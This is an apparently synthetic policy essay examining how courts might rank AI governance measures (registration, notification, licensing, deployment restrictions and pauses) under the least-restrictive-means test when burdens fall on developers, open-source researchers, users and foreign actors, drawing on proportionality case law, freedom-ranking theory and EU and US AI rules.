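# Ranking AI governance measures by restrictiveness when their burdens fall on different parties

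## The least-restrictive-means test and the AI measures it would rank

Many constitutions and human rights treaties allow a government to limit people's freedom for a good enough reason, provided that no less restrictive measure would work as well. Lawyers call this condition the necessity test, or the least-restrictive-means test. Courts have applied it to burials, demonstrations and the sale of sweets. Legislators are now drafting measures for advanced artificial intelligence, and a court that reviews one of them under this test will have to decide whether an equally effective alternative would have restricted freedom less.

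Suppose a legislature wants to ensure that no AI model able to help someone build a biological weapon reaches the public before a government body has tested it. It could license frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, so that they release nothing without permission. It could limit new models to vetted customers until the tests are done. Or it could pause the largest training runs, the computations that produce such models, until the testing body is operating. A developer that sells mainly to big corporations might call the limit on users the least restrictive option, because its customers would pass the vetting and no official could delay a launch. A small clinic that would fail the vetting would prefer the licence, because it would get the new models after a delay. Volunteers who adapt and republish open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone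 can download and run) might favour the pause, because they never train anything that large, whereas a licence would require them to hire a lawyer.

The example is invented, but American politicians and commentators were discussing versions of all three options in the autumn of 2026. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and would then require the department's approval before public deployment. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would let the government block the release of models it judges unsafe, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks behind the draft had stalled by the end of September. *Previewing the Debate Over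 Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) discusses proposals to stop AI companies from supplying AI for certain uses, such as workplace surveillance.

### The steps of proportionality review

Courts usually apply the necessity test as the third of four steps in proportionality review, which Bilchitz (2014) describes across several countries in *Necessity and proportionality*. The court first examines the government's aim, which must be legitimate in Germany and important enough to override a constitutional right in Canada. It then tests suitability, which requires that the measure advance the aim at all. At the necessity step, the court looks for another measure that would achieve the aim equally well while restricting less. If it finds none, it moves to balancing, where it weighs the measure's benefits against its burdens and may strike the measure down if the burdens are too great for what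 it achieves.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) applies the same steps to the limits that online platforms place on AI agents. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply them to the risk tests that European Union law requires developers of the most advanced models to carry out.

Bilchitz divides the necessity step into four tasks. The court identifies the possible alternatives, discards those that would not achieve the aim equally well, estimates how much each remaining alternative would restrict the right at stake, and compares them with the government's measure.

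Even listing the alternatives takes judgement, because a court has to decide which are feasible. In *S v Williams*, a 1995 South African case, the government defended whipping as a sentence for juveniles partly on the ground that it lacked the staff and buildings for other punishments. The judges took the shortage seriously but held that the state should find the resources, and they considered community service and correctional supervision as alternatives. A court could face a similar question about AI if it had to decide whether licensing is an alternative to a pause when no licensing agency exists. Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand AI systems. Under the reasoning in *Williams*, that difficulty might excuse a short pause but would be a poor excuse for a long one.

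The comparison at the end of the test requires ranking the options by how restrictive they are. Barak (2012), in *Necessity*, quotes an Israeli judgment that compares the options to a flight of steps: the legislator starts at the lowest and climbs only until the aim is achieved. Two of his examples show that the ranking can be easy. German food rules banned the sale of certain sweets made mostly of puffed rice with cocoa powder, so that nobody would mistake them for chocolate. The Constitutional Court held that a label would have been enough. In Israel, a statute required portfolio managers to obtain a licence, and made those with less than seven years' experience sit an exam even if they were already in business when the law took effect. The Supreme Court accepted the aim but found that the legislature could have burdened these working managers less by taking their experience into account.

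In the German case, the ban and the label would both have burdened the manufacturers, and in the Israeli case, the exam and its milder substitute would both have burdened the managers. Each court could therefore rank the options by how much they restricted one group. The three options for AI burden different people, so it is not obvious whose burden should determine the ranking.

### Equally effective alternatives

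The necessity test compares a measure only with equally effective alternatives, meaning those that achieve the stated aim to the same degree, which excludes many options. If a pause protects the public better than a licence does, the licence does not count against the pause at this step, even if the licence is much less restrictive. Whether the extra protection is worth the extra burden is a question for the balancing step.

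Judges and scholars disagree about how strictly to take the word "equally". Barak, as Bilchitz reports him, wants an alternative to match the government's measure in intensity and efficiency, and would exclude one that cost the state more. Bilchitz objects that hardly any alternative could pass. Even the German label would fail, since some shoppers don't read labels, while a ban prevents every mistaken purchase. Robert Alexy, the German legal theorist whose account of the test Bilchitz criticises, says only that the label and the ban protect consumers "broadly equally well". The Canadian Supreme Court set a still looser standard in the 2009 *Hutterian Brethren* case, where Chief Justice McLachlin held that an alternative need only achieve the government's objective "in a real and substantial manner".

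How a court reads the necessity test can determine the step at which a case is decided, as in the case of the Israeli separation barrier. Opponents proposed routes that would have harmed Palestinian residents less, and the military replied that those routes gave Israelis less security. The Israeli Supreme Court accepted the military's view, so the chosen route passed the necessity test, but the judges rejected it at the balancing step. On Bilchitz's looser reading, they could have rejected it at the necessity step by asking whether a small loss of security was worth a large gain for the residents. He concedes that this brings some balancing into the necessity test. Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the German Constitutional Court, thinks mixing the steps this way makes results less predictable and hides value judgements inside a test that looks neutral.

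There is a good reason to keep the strict reading when ranking AI measures. Once effectiveness is equal, only restrictiveness is left to compare, and the parties can't attribute their disagreement to different views about what works. However, fewer comparisons qualify. In a cybersecurity example, Mougan and colleagues compare three methods of testing whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The least burdensome method gives the model strong hints, so the model's failure is informative but its success proves little. The most burdensome is the most realistic and covers the most cases. Each method can reach some level of effectiveness that neither of the others reaches at a lower burden. All three therefore yield tests that count as "necessary", each at its own level, and the regulator has to choose among them by balancing.

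The outcome of the test also depends on how the government words its aim. Barak observes that the more narrowly a court describes the purpose, the harder it becomes to find a milder way of achieving it. If the aim is to slow the growth of AI capabilities, neither a licence nor a limit on users would work nearly as well as a pause. If the aim is to keep untested models away from the public, as in the example above, all three could achieve it to about the same degree, assuming that people obey them. The question of which measure is least restrictive arises only under a broader aim like the second.

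### "Less" and "least"

Courts use two wordings of the test. The German court asks whether the legislature could have chosen an equally effective means that infringed rights *less*. The Israeli court has said that the government must use the *least* injurious means. The European Court of Human Rights has used both. Lavrysen (2018), in *On sledgehammers and nutcrackers*, quotes a 2012 judgment requiring authorities to cause "the least possible prejudice" to rights, and another from the same year requiring them to rule out the possibility that an alternative would cause less damage.

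Dekhuijzen and De Hert (2025), in *Clarifying the Necessity Requirement in Proportionality Testing*, ask whether the test requires a less intrusive means or the least intrusive one. They write about European data protection law, where both terms have legal consequences. According to *New publication by Paul De Hert and Anja Dekhuijzen*, a notice from their Brussels research group, LSTS, the EU's Court of Justice applies a standard of less intrusive means when a company processes personal data to pursue its own "legitimate interests", while the separate rule of data minimisation requires the least intrusive means. The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, likewise tells legislators in a checklist to choose an option that is effective and "least intrusive".

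Under a "less restrictive" test, a challenger needs only one better alternative, and the court compares two measures. Some Israeli judges have required challengers to identify a specific, clear alternative that limits the right significantly less. Bilchitz thinks this demands too little of the government, because the state should justify its own limits on rights. Under a "least restrictive" test, the court compares the measure with every alternative anyone can think of. Justice Harry Blackmun of the US Supreme Court remarked in 1979 that a judge who could not come up with something a little less restrictive would be "unimaginative indeed". For example, if a licensing agency may take ninety days to decide an application, a judge could suggest eighty-nine.

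Judge Paul Lemmens of the European Court raised a related complaint in 2018. Turkish security forces had killed the applicants' children, and the authorities then refused to let the parents bury them in the cemetery of their choice. Lemmens agreed that Turkey had violated the parents' rights, because officials had taken such a severe step without considering any alternative. But he rejected the general principle in the judgment. He said that, read literally, it leaves a government only one lawful option, although the Convention is supposed to leave it a choice. He would treat the failure to adopt a milder measure as one factor among others. Lavrysen describes the split as between a duty to *adopt* the less restrictive means and a duty merely to *consider* it, and he finds that the court had not settled on either.

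Alexy argues that the test does not limit the legislature to a single lawful option. He says it forbids unnecessary sacrifices of rights but lets the legislature replace a rejected measure with any that is at least as mild as the alternative. Bilchitz replies that the replacement must also pass the test. If a milder and equally effective measure exists, the replacement fails too, and the process repeats until no milder, equally effective measure remains.

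Bilchitz seems right about where the process stops, but whether the legislature ends up with one lawful option depends on the ranking. Let M be the measure under review and N any equally effective alternative.

- The demand for a "less" restrictive means: M passes if no N is less restrictive than M.
- The demand for the "least" restrictive means: M passes if M is at most as restrictive as every N.

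If every pair of measures can be ranked, ties included, the two demands are equivalent. If no N is less restrictive than M, then every N is at least as restrictive as M, so M is the least restrictive measure, possibly tied with others.

The choice between the two demands matters most when measures can't be ranked. Suppose a licence and a pause are the only candidates, and they are neither equally restrictive nor is one less restrictive than the other. Both meet the first demand, because neither has a less restrictive alternative, but neither meets the second, because neither is the least restrictive. A court that asks only whether a less restrictive means exists can uphold whichever measure the legislature chose, while a court that insists on the least restrictive means must reject both or find some way to rank them.

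### Five measures and four parties

Legislators and commentators use words like "licensing" and "pause" loosely. The measures can be distinguished more exactly by what each forbids and what must happen before the prohibition ends.

| Measure | What it forbids | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Offering a model, or operating as a developer | Someone enters the model or the developer on an official list |
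| Notification | Passing a set threshold, or leaving a set event unreported | The developer tells the authority |
| Licensing | An activity such as training or release | The authority gives permission |
| Deployment restriction | Certain kinds of release, users or uses | The authority changes the rule |
| Pause | All activity of a certain kind | A date passes or a stated event occurs |

Registration in this sense is compulsory, but many existing registers are looser. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) notes that the Dutch standard for public-sector algorithms permits registration before deployment without requiring it, and cites a finding that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. Voluntary registration does not prohibit anyone from deploying an unregistered algorithm. Another question is whether a register covers the algorithm alone or the whole system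 that uses it to make decisions.

Notification requires a developer to disclose information but not to get anyone's consent. One example is the safety incident reporting required by recent state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers these requirements in California, New York and Illinois.

A licence can govern a model's release, but it differs from a deployment restriction in that a developer can apply, satisfy the authority and go ahead. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, describe "approval regulation", a licensing scheme that could control training, the publication of a model's weights (its trained parameters) and access through an API, the interface by which outside software calls a model. A deployment restriction has no application process. A rule barring sales for workplace surveillance, for example, binds a developer with a perfect safety record as much as any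 other. A power to block a particular model, like the one in the Senate draft, is also a deployment restriction, because developers may release models until the government objects.

The people who have to stop work under a pause usually can't end it themselves. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would keep its pause in force until a new federal agency is running and has established rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers could do little to speed that up. A pause also requires a definition of the activity that must stop. Lorica asks whether a ban on AI that improves itself would cover a developer that uses a coding agent to improve its training software, and doubts that anyone could enforce such a ban without a clear answer.

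Some proposals don't fit neatly into one row of the table. Lorica mentions a requirement that laboratories evaluate a model before using it to build the next one. This is a licence if an authority must approve the result. If the laboratory judges the result itself, the requirement is weaker than a licence, and the table has no row for it.

These measures affect four groups. *Developers* train models and decide how to release them. *Open-source researchers* study, modify and republish open-weight models, whether at a university, at a company or in their spare time. *Users* are anyone who uses a model, including businesses that build products on someone else's. *Foreign actors* do any of these things from outside the legislating country.

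The groups overlap. Every foreign actor is also a developer, a researcher or a user, and a foreign company that trains a model and studies and publishes open-weight versions of it belongs to three groups. A university laboratory that adapts a downloaded model and relies on it for experiments is both a researcher and a user. Tallying losses group by group risks counting such a party's losses more than once.

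A measure's burden on a party is the freedom, money, time or access the party loses because of it. A large developer would probably put registration on the lowest of Barak's steps and the pause near the top. The volunteers in the opening example would put the pause below registration, because they would have to fill in a form to register but the pause would not burden them at all. Both may be right about their own burdens. Since they rank the measures differently, "least restrictive" may not pick out a single measure.

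## What makes a measure more restrictive for a single party

The large developer and the volunteers disagree because each looks at its own losses. A single party can also have trouble ranking two measures, because one measure may restrict it less in one respect and more in another.

### Five dimensions of restrictiveness

At least five things affect how much a measure restricts a party. *Severity* is how much the party loses in an activity the measure covers. *Range* is how many of its activities the measure covers, and *duration* is how long the measure lasts. *Certainty* is how well the party can predict what the measure forbids and when it will end. The fifth is the *kind* of interference, which may be a duty to hand over information, a condition the party must meet before acting, or a prohibition it can do nothing to lift.

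Ranking measures by the kind of burden they impose can give a different order from ranking them by its severity. In a German case that Bilchitz discusses, tobacco manufacturers objected to printing health warnings on their packets. He suggests that making them contribute to a public education or advertising campaign would have restricted their rights less. That is plausible if control over their packaging matters most. But contributing to the campaign might cost much more than printing the warnings, and a manufacturer that cared mainly about money would then prefer to print them.

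Suppose a developer has just finished a model and wants to release it, while the legislature is choosing between two equally effective measures. The first bans everyone from training or releasing advanced models for four months, with an end date fixed in the statute. The second lets the developer keep training but requires a licence for each release, and the authority has no deadline for deciding. The developer's lawyers expect it to get a licence eventually, with an 80 per cent chance that this takes one month and a 20 per cent chance that it takes twelve.

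| Dimension | Four-month pause | Open-ended licensing | Milder for this developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | No release | No release while waiting, plus the cost of applying | Pause |
| Range | Training and release | Release only | Licensing |
| Duration | Four months, once | 3.2 months on average, for each release | Depends on the number of releases |
| Certainty | A fixed date | One month or twelve | Pause |
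| Kind | Prohibition | Condition | Licensing |

The average wait for a licence is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 12 = 3.2 months, so for one release licensing delays the developer less than the four-month pause does. For two releases the licensing delay averages 6.4 months in total, while the pause still lasts four.

Even if one measure had more entries in the last column, that would not show it was more restrictive, because the five dimensions need not be equally important and someone else might have divided them into four or seven. The developer's own circumstances matter more. A developer with enough cash for six months without new revenue would choose the pause, which it will survive, over licensing, which carries a one-in-five chance of bankruptcy. A richer competitor that does the same work and faces the same odds would choose licensing if it can wait a year for new revenue and loses most when its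 computers stand idle.

A court could ask the developer which measure it prefers. The answer would be useful evidence of which one restricts it less, but a developer might prefer the more restrictive measure. For example, it might welcome strict licensing because it expects its rivals to fail the tests.

Some measures are still easy to compare. If applying for a licence involves everything that registration does and more, then registration is at least as mild on every dimension, and the ranking holds whichever dimension matters most. Neither the pause nor the licence involves everything the other does, so ranking them requires a way to reduce the five dimensions to one, or a reason to ignore some of them.

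### Counting the options left open

One way to get a single scale is to count the options each measure leaves the party, and treat the measure that leaves the most as the least restrictive. Byskov (2019), in *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means*, calls this the quantitative reading of the test, which he discusses as a principle of public health ethics. In his example, two measures would each stop a man from spreading an infectious disease. Both keep the man away from work and let him see his family, but the second also keeps him away from his friends, so the first is less restrictive.

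Few people would dispute that result, since the first measure leaves open everything the second does and more. The comparison is harder when each measure leaves open something the other closes. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) showed that three modest-looking assumptions are enough to settle every such case.

Let A and B be the sets of options that two measures leave open, each finite and containing at least one option. The aim is to rank such sets by how much freedom of choice they offer. The ranking must be transitive, so that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. Pattanaik and Xu add three axioms:

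- *Indifference between no-choice situations*: any two sets that contain a single option offer the same freedom.
- *Strict monotonicity*: a set of two different options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- *Independence*: if option x is in neither A nor B, adding x to both leaves their ranking unchanged.

The only ranking that satisfies all three conditions is by number of options, so A offers at least as much freedom as B exactly when A contains at least as many options.

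For example, suppose one measure lets a developer publish a model's weights or offer the model as a hosted service, and another lets it use the model internally or sell it to the government. By the first axiom, {weights} and {internal use} offer the same freedom. By independence, they still do when the hosted service is added to both, so {weights, hosted service} equals {internal use, hosted service}. By the first axiom, {hosted service} also equals {government sale}, and adding internal use to both gives {internal use, hosted service} equals {internal use, government sale}. By transitivity, the two measures leave the developer equally free. Replacing one option at a time works for sets of any size, so all sets with the same number of options offer equal freedom. By strict monotonicity, two options offer more freedom than one, and by independence this remains true when the same further options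 are added to both sets, so larger sets offer more freedom.

This gives a complete ordering, so a court could always name the least restrictive measure, possibly tied with others. But the first axiom implies that a developer that may only release its best model is as free as one that may only delete it, which is hard to accept. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected to ranking freedom without regard to what the options are worth. Byskov quotes his remark that it would be odd to consider a person no less free when choosing between "bad", "awful" and "gruesome" options than when choosing between good, excellent and superb ones.

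The independence axiom causes a different problem because it ignores how similar the options are. A set containing only the option to publish weights ranks as equal to a set containing only the option to offer a hosted service, since each has one option. If both sets gain the option to publish the same weights under a different file name, the first contains the same thing twice and the second contains two real alternatives, yet the axiom still ranks them as equal. Pattanaik and Xu themselves illustrated this problem with a train and two cars that differ only in colour. In court, a government lawyer could make a harsh measure look generous by describing one permitted release as thirty options, one for each day of the month.

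### Which freedoms a measure takes away

Byskov wants to replace counting with a qualitative approach, in which a measure is restrictive to the extent that it limits especially valuable freedoms. He draws on Sen's capability approach, which describes people's well-being by what they are really able to do and be, given their money, health and other constraints. For example, isolation restricts a disabled person who depends on relatives for care more than it restricts someone who can manage alone, even if both must stay in the same kind of room for the same number of days.

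He raises three objections to counting. People care about things other than freedom, such as fairness and stopping the disease. Some interventions also add to freedom, as when a subsidy lets poor families afford a vaccine that was already legal. And some freedoms matter more than others, as caring for one's children matters more than choosing between two equally good brands of washing liquid. A measure that takes away one valuable freedom can therefore be worse than one that takes away several trivial ones.

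The third objection is the best, and it applies to AI with little change. A rule against publishing research on a model's dangers would remove one option from a university laboratory. A rule that standardised the layout of the laboratory's technical reports might remove a hundred, but few researchers would call it more restrictive.

The first objection is weaker. Byskov grants that a defender of counting could add an "all else equal" clause and count lost options only after considering effectiveness, fairness and other concerns. He replies that the view would then no longer be quantitative, because those concerns would come first. But proportionality review already deals with them at separate steps. A court can hold effectiveness fixed, measure lost freedom however it likes, and consider fairness when it balances. Byskov's alternative, on which the least restrictive means might be the most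 cost-efficient balance of freedom and effectiveness, would put all of the balancing into the necessity test.

The qualitative reading also needs a list of valuable freedoms, and Byskov leaves most of that list to others. He thinks a universal list would include only basics such as health care, nutrition and housing, with further items depending on the circumstances. The basics don't help a developer compare a pause with a licence, and the parties would dispute the further items that might. Even his example of a ban on sugary drinks in public institutions depends on stipulating that buying such a drink is not a valuable choice in itself, and the people who buy them may disagree.

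He accepts that the number of options still matters, but doesn't say how many small freedoms outweigh a large one. His reading therefore gives only a partial ordering. It can rank two measures when one takes away both more options and more valuable ones, but it leaves many other pairs unranked.

### Ranking by kind of interference

Another approach ranks measures by kind, regardless of their details. One example is the "intervention ladder" in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health ethical issues* (2007), a British report on how far a state may go to improve people's health. On the lowest rung, the government does nothing or monitors the situation. Above that it informs people, enables them to act differently, changes the default option, offers incentives, imposes disincentives, restricts choice and, at the top, eliminates choice. Measures on higher rungs need stronger justification.

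The ladder does not fit AI measures neatly. "Provide information" means the government informs the public, whereas a notification duty makes a developer inform the government. A duty to hand over information, usually the mildest of the three kinds of interference, therefore has no rung of its own. "Restrict choice" covers both a deployment restriction and a licence.

In *Snakes and Ladders*, Dawson (2016) argues that the ladder's rungs are in no clear order even for public health. Monitoring a disease can take a lot of work, unlike doing nothing. A new cycle lane ranks above an information campaign, although it restricts nobody and gives cyclists somewhere to ride. Disincentives rank above incentives, but he doubts that taxing tobacco interferes with smokers more than paying them to quit does. He concludes that the ladder has no clear metric and rests only on "a vague idea" that some things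 are more restrictive than others.

Dawson's deeper complaint is that the ladder measures only liberty, although the Nuffield Council on Bioethics says in its report that other values count too. The Council warned that the ladder was not a "formulaic device" and that policymakers should weigh benefits against lost freedom. According to Dawson, the British coalition government nevertheless used the ladder to justify voluntary deals with industry.

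That complaint is weaker against a necessity test that compares only equally effective measures. Dawson calls this narrower use of the idea "pretty trivial", since nobody would choose more restriction than the goal requires. It would be trivial if everyone could tell which of two measures restricts more, but the developer with six months' cash and its richer competitor would each claim to be choosing the milder one.

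Griffiths and West (2015), in *A balanced intervention ladder*, object that the ladder starts from "do nothing", as if any intervention must reduce people's autonomy. They propose a two-sided ladder because an intervention can also increase autonomy. An AI measure might do the same. If hospitals refuse to buy untested models and a small developer can't afford the tests, a free government testing service gives the developer a chance to sell to them. A register that gives access to that service could, on balance, leave the developer with more freedom than no measure would.

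### The German and American legal rankings

Courts also rank measures by kind. Bavarian authorities refused to let a qualified pharmacist open a shop because state law allowed a new pharmacy only if the public needed it and existing pharmacies would not suffer too much. In its 1958 *Pharmacy* judgment, the German Constitutional Court struck down the rule and distinguished three levels of interference with the freedom to pursue an occupation.

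1. Rules on how people practise an occupation, such as opening hours. Reasonable considerations of the public good are enough to justify them.
2. Personal entry conditions, such as a degree or an exam. These must protect an important public interest.
3. Entry conditions outside the applicant's control, such as a quota. These must avert a serious danger, proven or highly probable, to a public interest of exceptional importance.

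The legislature may move up a level only if the lower one would very probably fail. The ranking is intuitive because an applicant can study for an exam but can't change how many pharmacies a town already has.

An AI licence could fall on any of the three levels, depending on its terms. If an established developer needs approval for each model it releases, the rule governs how it practises its occupation. If a company must show that it has secure computers and competent staff before it may train advanced models, the licence is a personal entry condition. If the authority will issue only five licences, the sixth applicant faces a condition outside its control.

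A pause is also outside any developer's control, which suggests the highest level. But a company that may continue to train smaller models has lost its occupation only if training the largest models counts as a separate one. The German court faced a similar problem in 1960, when it reviewed limits on the number of doctors who could treat patients under public health insurance. The limits formally regulated how doctors practised, but most doctors could not earn a living without these patients. Because the effect was so severe, the judges demanded a justification close to that for the third level, although limits of this kind would normally rank lower.

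American courts are more suspicious of a *prior restraint*, an order or licensing rule that stops people from publishing, than of a penalty afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that had closed a scandal sheet as a public nuisance, and in 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote in 1976 that the threat of later punishment "chills" speech while a prior restraint "freezes" it. But most people would accept a week's delay in publishing sooner than a year in prison, even though American law treats the delay as the worse kind of restriction.

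The presumption against prior restraint can be overcome. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film licensing case, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly and, if it wanted to ban a film, to go to court and prove its case. Whether courts uphold a licensing scheme therefore depends partly on its duration and certainty.

Mark and Scher apply this body of law to AI. They regard a system for classifying AI research as a classic prior restraint, lawful only if the government shows that publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They call approval before a model's release an "administrative prior restraint" and expect courts to permit it if the procedure protects applicants. The open-ended licence in the example above would then be vulnerable to legal challenge, because the authority has no deadline and applicants therefore get little of the protection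 required under *Freedman*.

This matters for model weights only if publishing them counts as speech. Mark and Scher think the US Constitution probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They rely on the case of Daniel Bernstein, an academic who needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel sided with him in 1999, holding that programmers use source code to exchange ideas. The panel expressed no opinion on object code, the version a machine runs, and the court later withdrew the judgment for a rehearing that never took place. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court treated object code as speech too, but it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

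Weights resemble object code, since they are long lists of numbers that nobody reads for meaning. But researchers publish them so that colleagues can examine and build on their work, which is close to what Bernstein wanted to do. A court that followed *Corley* could accept that weights are speech and still uphold a licence aimed at a model's ability to help build weapons. The question is open, though Mark and Scher's answer seems more likely than not to be right for a rule that concerns only what a model can do.

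If a court did treat weights as speech, the German and American rankings could put the same two measures in opposite orders. In the United States, a licence requirement for publishing weights would attract the presumption, but a pause on training might not, because a judge might not see the computation it stops as speech. In Germany, the licence requirement could fall on the lowest level and the pause on the highest.

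### Asking the people a measure restricts

Researchers can rank measures by asking people who have lived under them. Psychiatry allows a direct comparison because guidelines tell hospital staff to use the least restrictive way of controlling a violent patient. The two main options are seclusion (locking the patient alone in a room) and mechanical restraint (strapping the patient to a bed). Some countries use only one of these, and others regard that one as inhumane. A systematic review, *Effects of Seclusion and Restraint in Adult Psychiatry*, reports two randomised trials in which the measures were about equally effective, as the necessity test requires before restrictiveness is compared.

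One of those trials, *A Randomized Controlled Comparison of Seclusion and Mechanical Restraint in Inpatient Settings* (Bergk and colleagues, 2011), also recorded how patients experienced each measure. It included 102 patients in southern Germany between 2004 and 2006. When coercion seemed unavoidable, staff opened a sealed envelope that assigned the patient to seclusion or restraint, unless the psychiatrist or the patient had a definite preference. Only 26 patients were assigned at random, 12 to seclusion and 14 to restraint. About four weeks later, each rated 29 statements about the experience, such as "I felt my dignity taken away", on a scale from 1 to 5.

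The median score was 1.88 for seclusion and 2.14 for restraint, a difference that chance could easily produce. Restrained patients reported less fear, with a median of 1.00 against 2.25 for secluded patients. The trial stopped at half its planned size after a ministry required constant monitoring of restrained patients, and a trial that small could easily miss a real difference. Bergk and colleagues' conclusion that neither measure can be classed as less restrictive is therefore too strong.

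The spread of scores may be more informative than the medians. Scores ran from 1.24 to 4.24 for seclusion and from 1.28 to 4.00 for restraint, so under each measure some patients reported little distress and others a great deal. This suggests that some patients might rank the two measures differently from others, but the data can't confirm it because each patient rated only one. The researchers recommended letting patients choose between the two where possible.

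The team interviewed 60 of the 102 patients again, on average about seventeen months after the event. Ratings of seclusion had barely changed, but ratings of restraint had become much worse. *Subjective Distress After Seclusion or Mechanical Restraint* (2013) reports average ratings of 2.5 for seclusion and 3.7 for restraint at this second interview. The team concluded that seclusion might be less restrictive for most patients.

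This second result also needs caution. Most of the original patients were not randomly assigned to their measure, and among these, the restrained patients had been more violent than the secluded ones. Restraint had also lasted twelve hours on average and seclusion six, so the patients may have been objecting to the duration as much as to the restraint itself. Still, if time alone can change people's answers, a legislature that surveys developers during a pause may get different answers than it would a year later. Bergk and colleagues also suggest that patients in hospitals that use only one measure may find it less restrictive because they expect it. Similarly, a medical software company, which already needs approval before it can sell, might find an AI licence less restrictive than a chatbot maker would.

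## Who bears the burden of each AI measure

An AI licence would bind the chatbot maker, but some of the burden would fall on people not named in the law. The company might raise its prices, keep a model out of the country or stop publishing weights, which would affect its customers and the researchers who study its models. To rank measures by restrictiveness, a court needs to know about these losses as well as the duties written into the law.

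### The party named in the law and the party that pays

Economists draw the same distinction for taxes. A government may collect a tax from sellers, but the sellers recover some of it by charging more. In a competitive market, buyers end up paying a share s / (s + d) of a small tax, where a 1 per cent price rise leads sellers to supply s per cent more and buyers to purchase d per cent less.

A rule that made developers run a check on every sale would work much like a tax on each sale. Users would pay a share of the cost equal to s/(s + d), where s and d are the percentages by which supply rises and demand falls when the price rises 1%. If s is 2 and d is 1, users pay two-thirds of the cost. If users can easily switch to a model the rule doesn't cover, such as a free open-weight one, d might be 8, and they pay only a fifth.

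The formula is only a rough guide for AI, because a handful of companies sell the most capable models. It also doesn't apply to costs that don't depend on how much a developer sells, such as the cost of preparing a licence application. A developer that already charges its most profitable price would earn less by raising it, so it has to absorb these costs. A smaller developer may leave the market or never enter it. A compliance team costing $2 million a year would take 0.4 per cent of a company's revenue if that revenue were $500 million, but 40 per cent if it were $5 million. Users of the smaller company might lose their supplier as a result, even though users of the larger one would notice no change.

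Users can also bear a burden, because they lose access when a developer withholds a model. This loss involves no payment, so an estimate of compliance costs will not include it.

### Registration

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that supplies a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, must register itself and the system in an EU database before selling it. Public authorities that use such systems must register too. A supplier outside the EU has the same duty and must also appoint a representative inside the EU. High-risk open-source systems are not exempt.

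The database entry takes little work, but the other requirements for high-risk systems cost more. In the memorandum to its 2021 draft of the Act, the European Commission estimated that a supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to meet them for an average system worth about €170,000, and perhaps another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. Users would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time to oversee the system. On these figures, a user that kept the system for three years would spend more than the supplier, although the Act places most of its duties on suppliers. The estimate is old and of little use for chatbots, but few official estimates cover both parties.

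Registration could also burden people who never register. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a paper on disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing of AI in the United States, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) warn that registration may undermine independent evaluation. If it did, the academics and volunteers who test other people's models would bear the burden.

### Notification

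The AI Act places a separate duty on developers of the largest general-purpose models. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using, or learning that they will use, more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. The Commission publishes a list of these models, but developers don't have to wait for a model to be listed before releasing it.

The notice is little more than a letter, but the Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A court that ranks notification as a mild measure should check whether other duties come with it.

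Developers of open-weight models don't have to write the technical documentation that regulators and downstream companies would otherwise receive, provided they use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. They still need a policy for complying with copyright law and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover the most capable open-weight models, which are above the systemic-risk threshold.

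Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, people who adapt a downloaded model generally take on a developer's duties only if their changes use more than a third of the computation that went into the original, so most of them avoid those duties.

Researchers and ordinary users can still lose access to a model. In 2024 Meta released versions of Llama that could process images as well as text, under a licence that excluded individuals and companies based in the EU. The licence still let people there use finished products built on these versions, so ordinary users lost much less than researchers, who lost access to the weights. Meta blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation, but its main dispute at the time was over data protection. The case is good evidence of how a developer may respond to European rules, though it is weak evidence of the burden imposed by the notification duty.

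American states have concentrated on incident reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

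Incident-reporting duties may be lighter for a developer that has published its model's weights. The deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, and it can't see what people do with copies on their own computers. A company that hosts its model sees far more and so has more to report. Its users may also bear a small burden, since a report could describe what they were doing at the time of the incident.

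Federal reporting duties are still only proposals. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, combined incident reporting with independent audits and risk-management frameworks. Its requirements varied with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). This would have limited the fixed costs that drive small companies out of the market. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

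### Licensing

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the Act a full licensing regime and note that independent verification organisations, rather than the government, would test the models. They add that the Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

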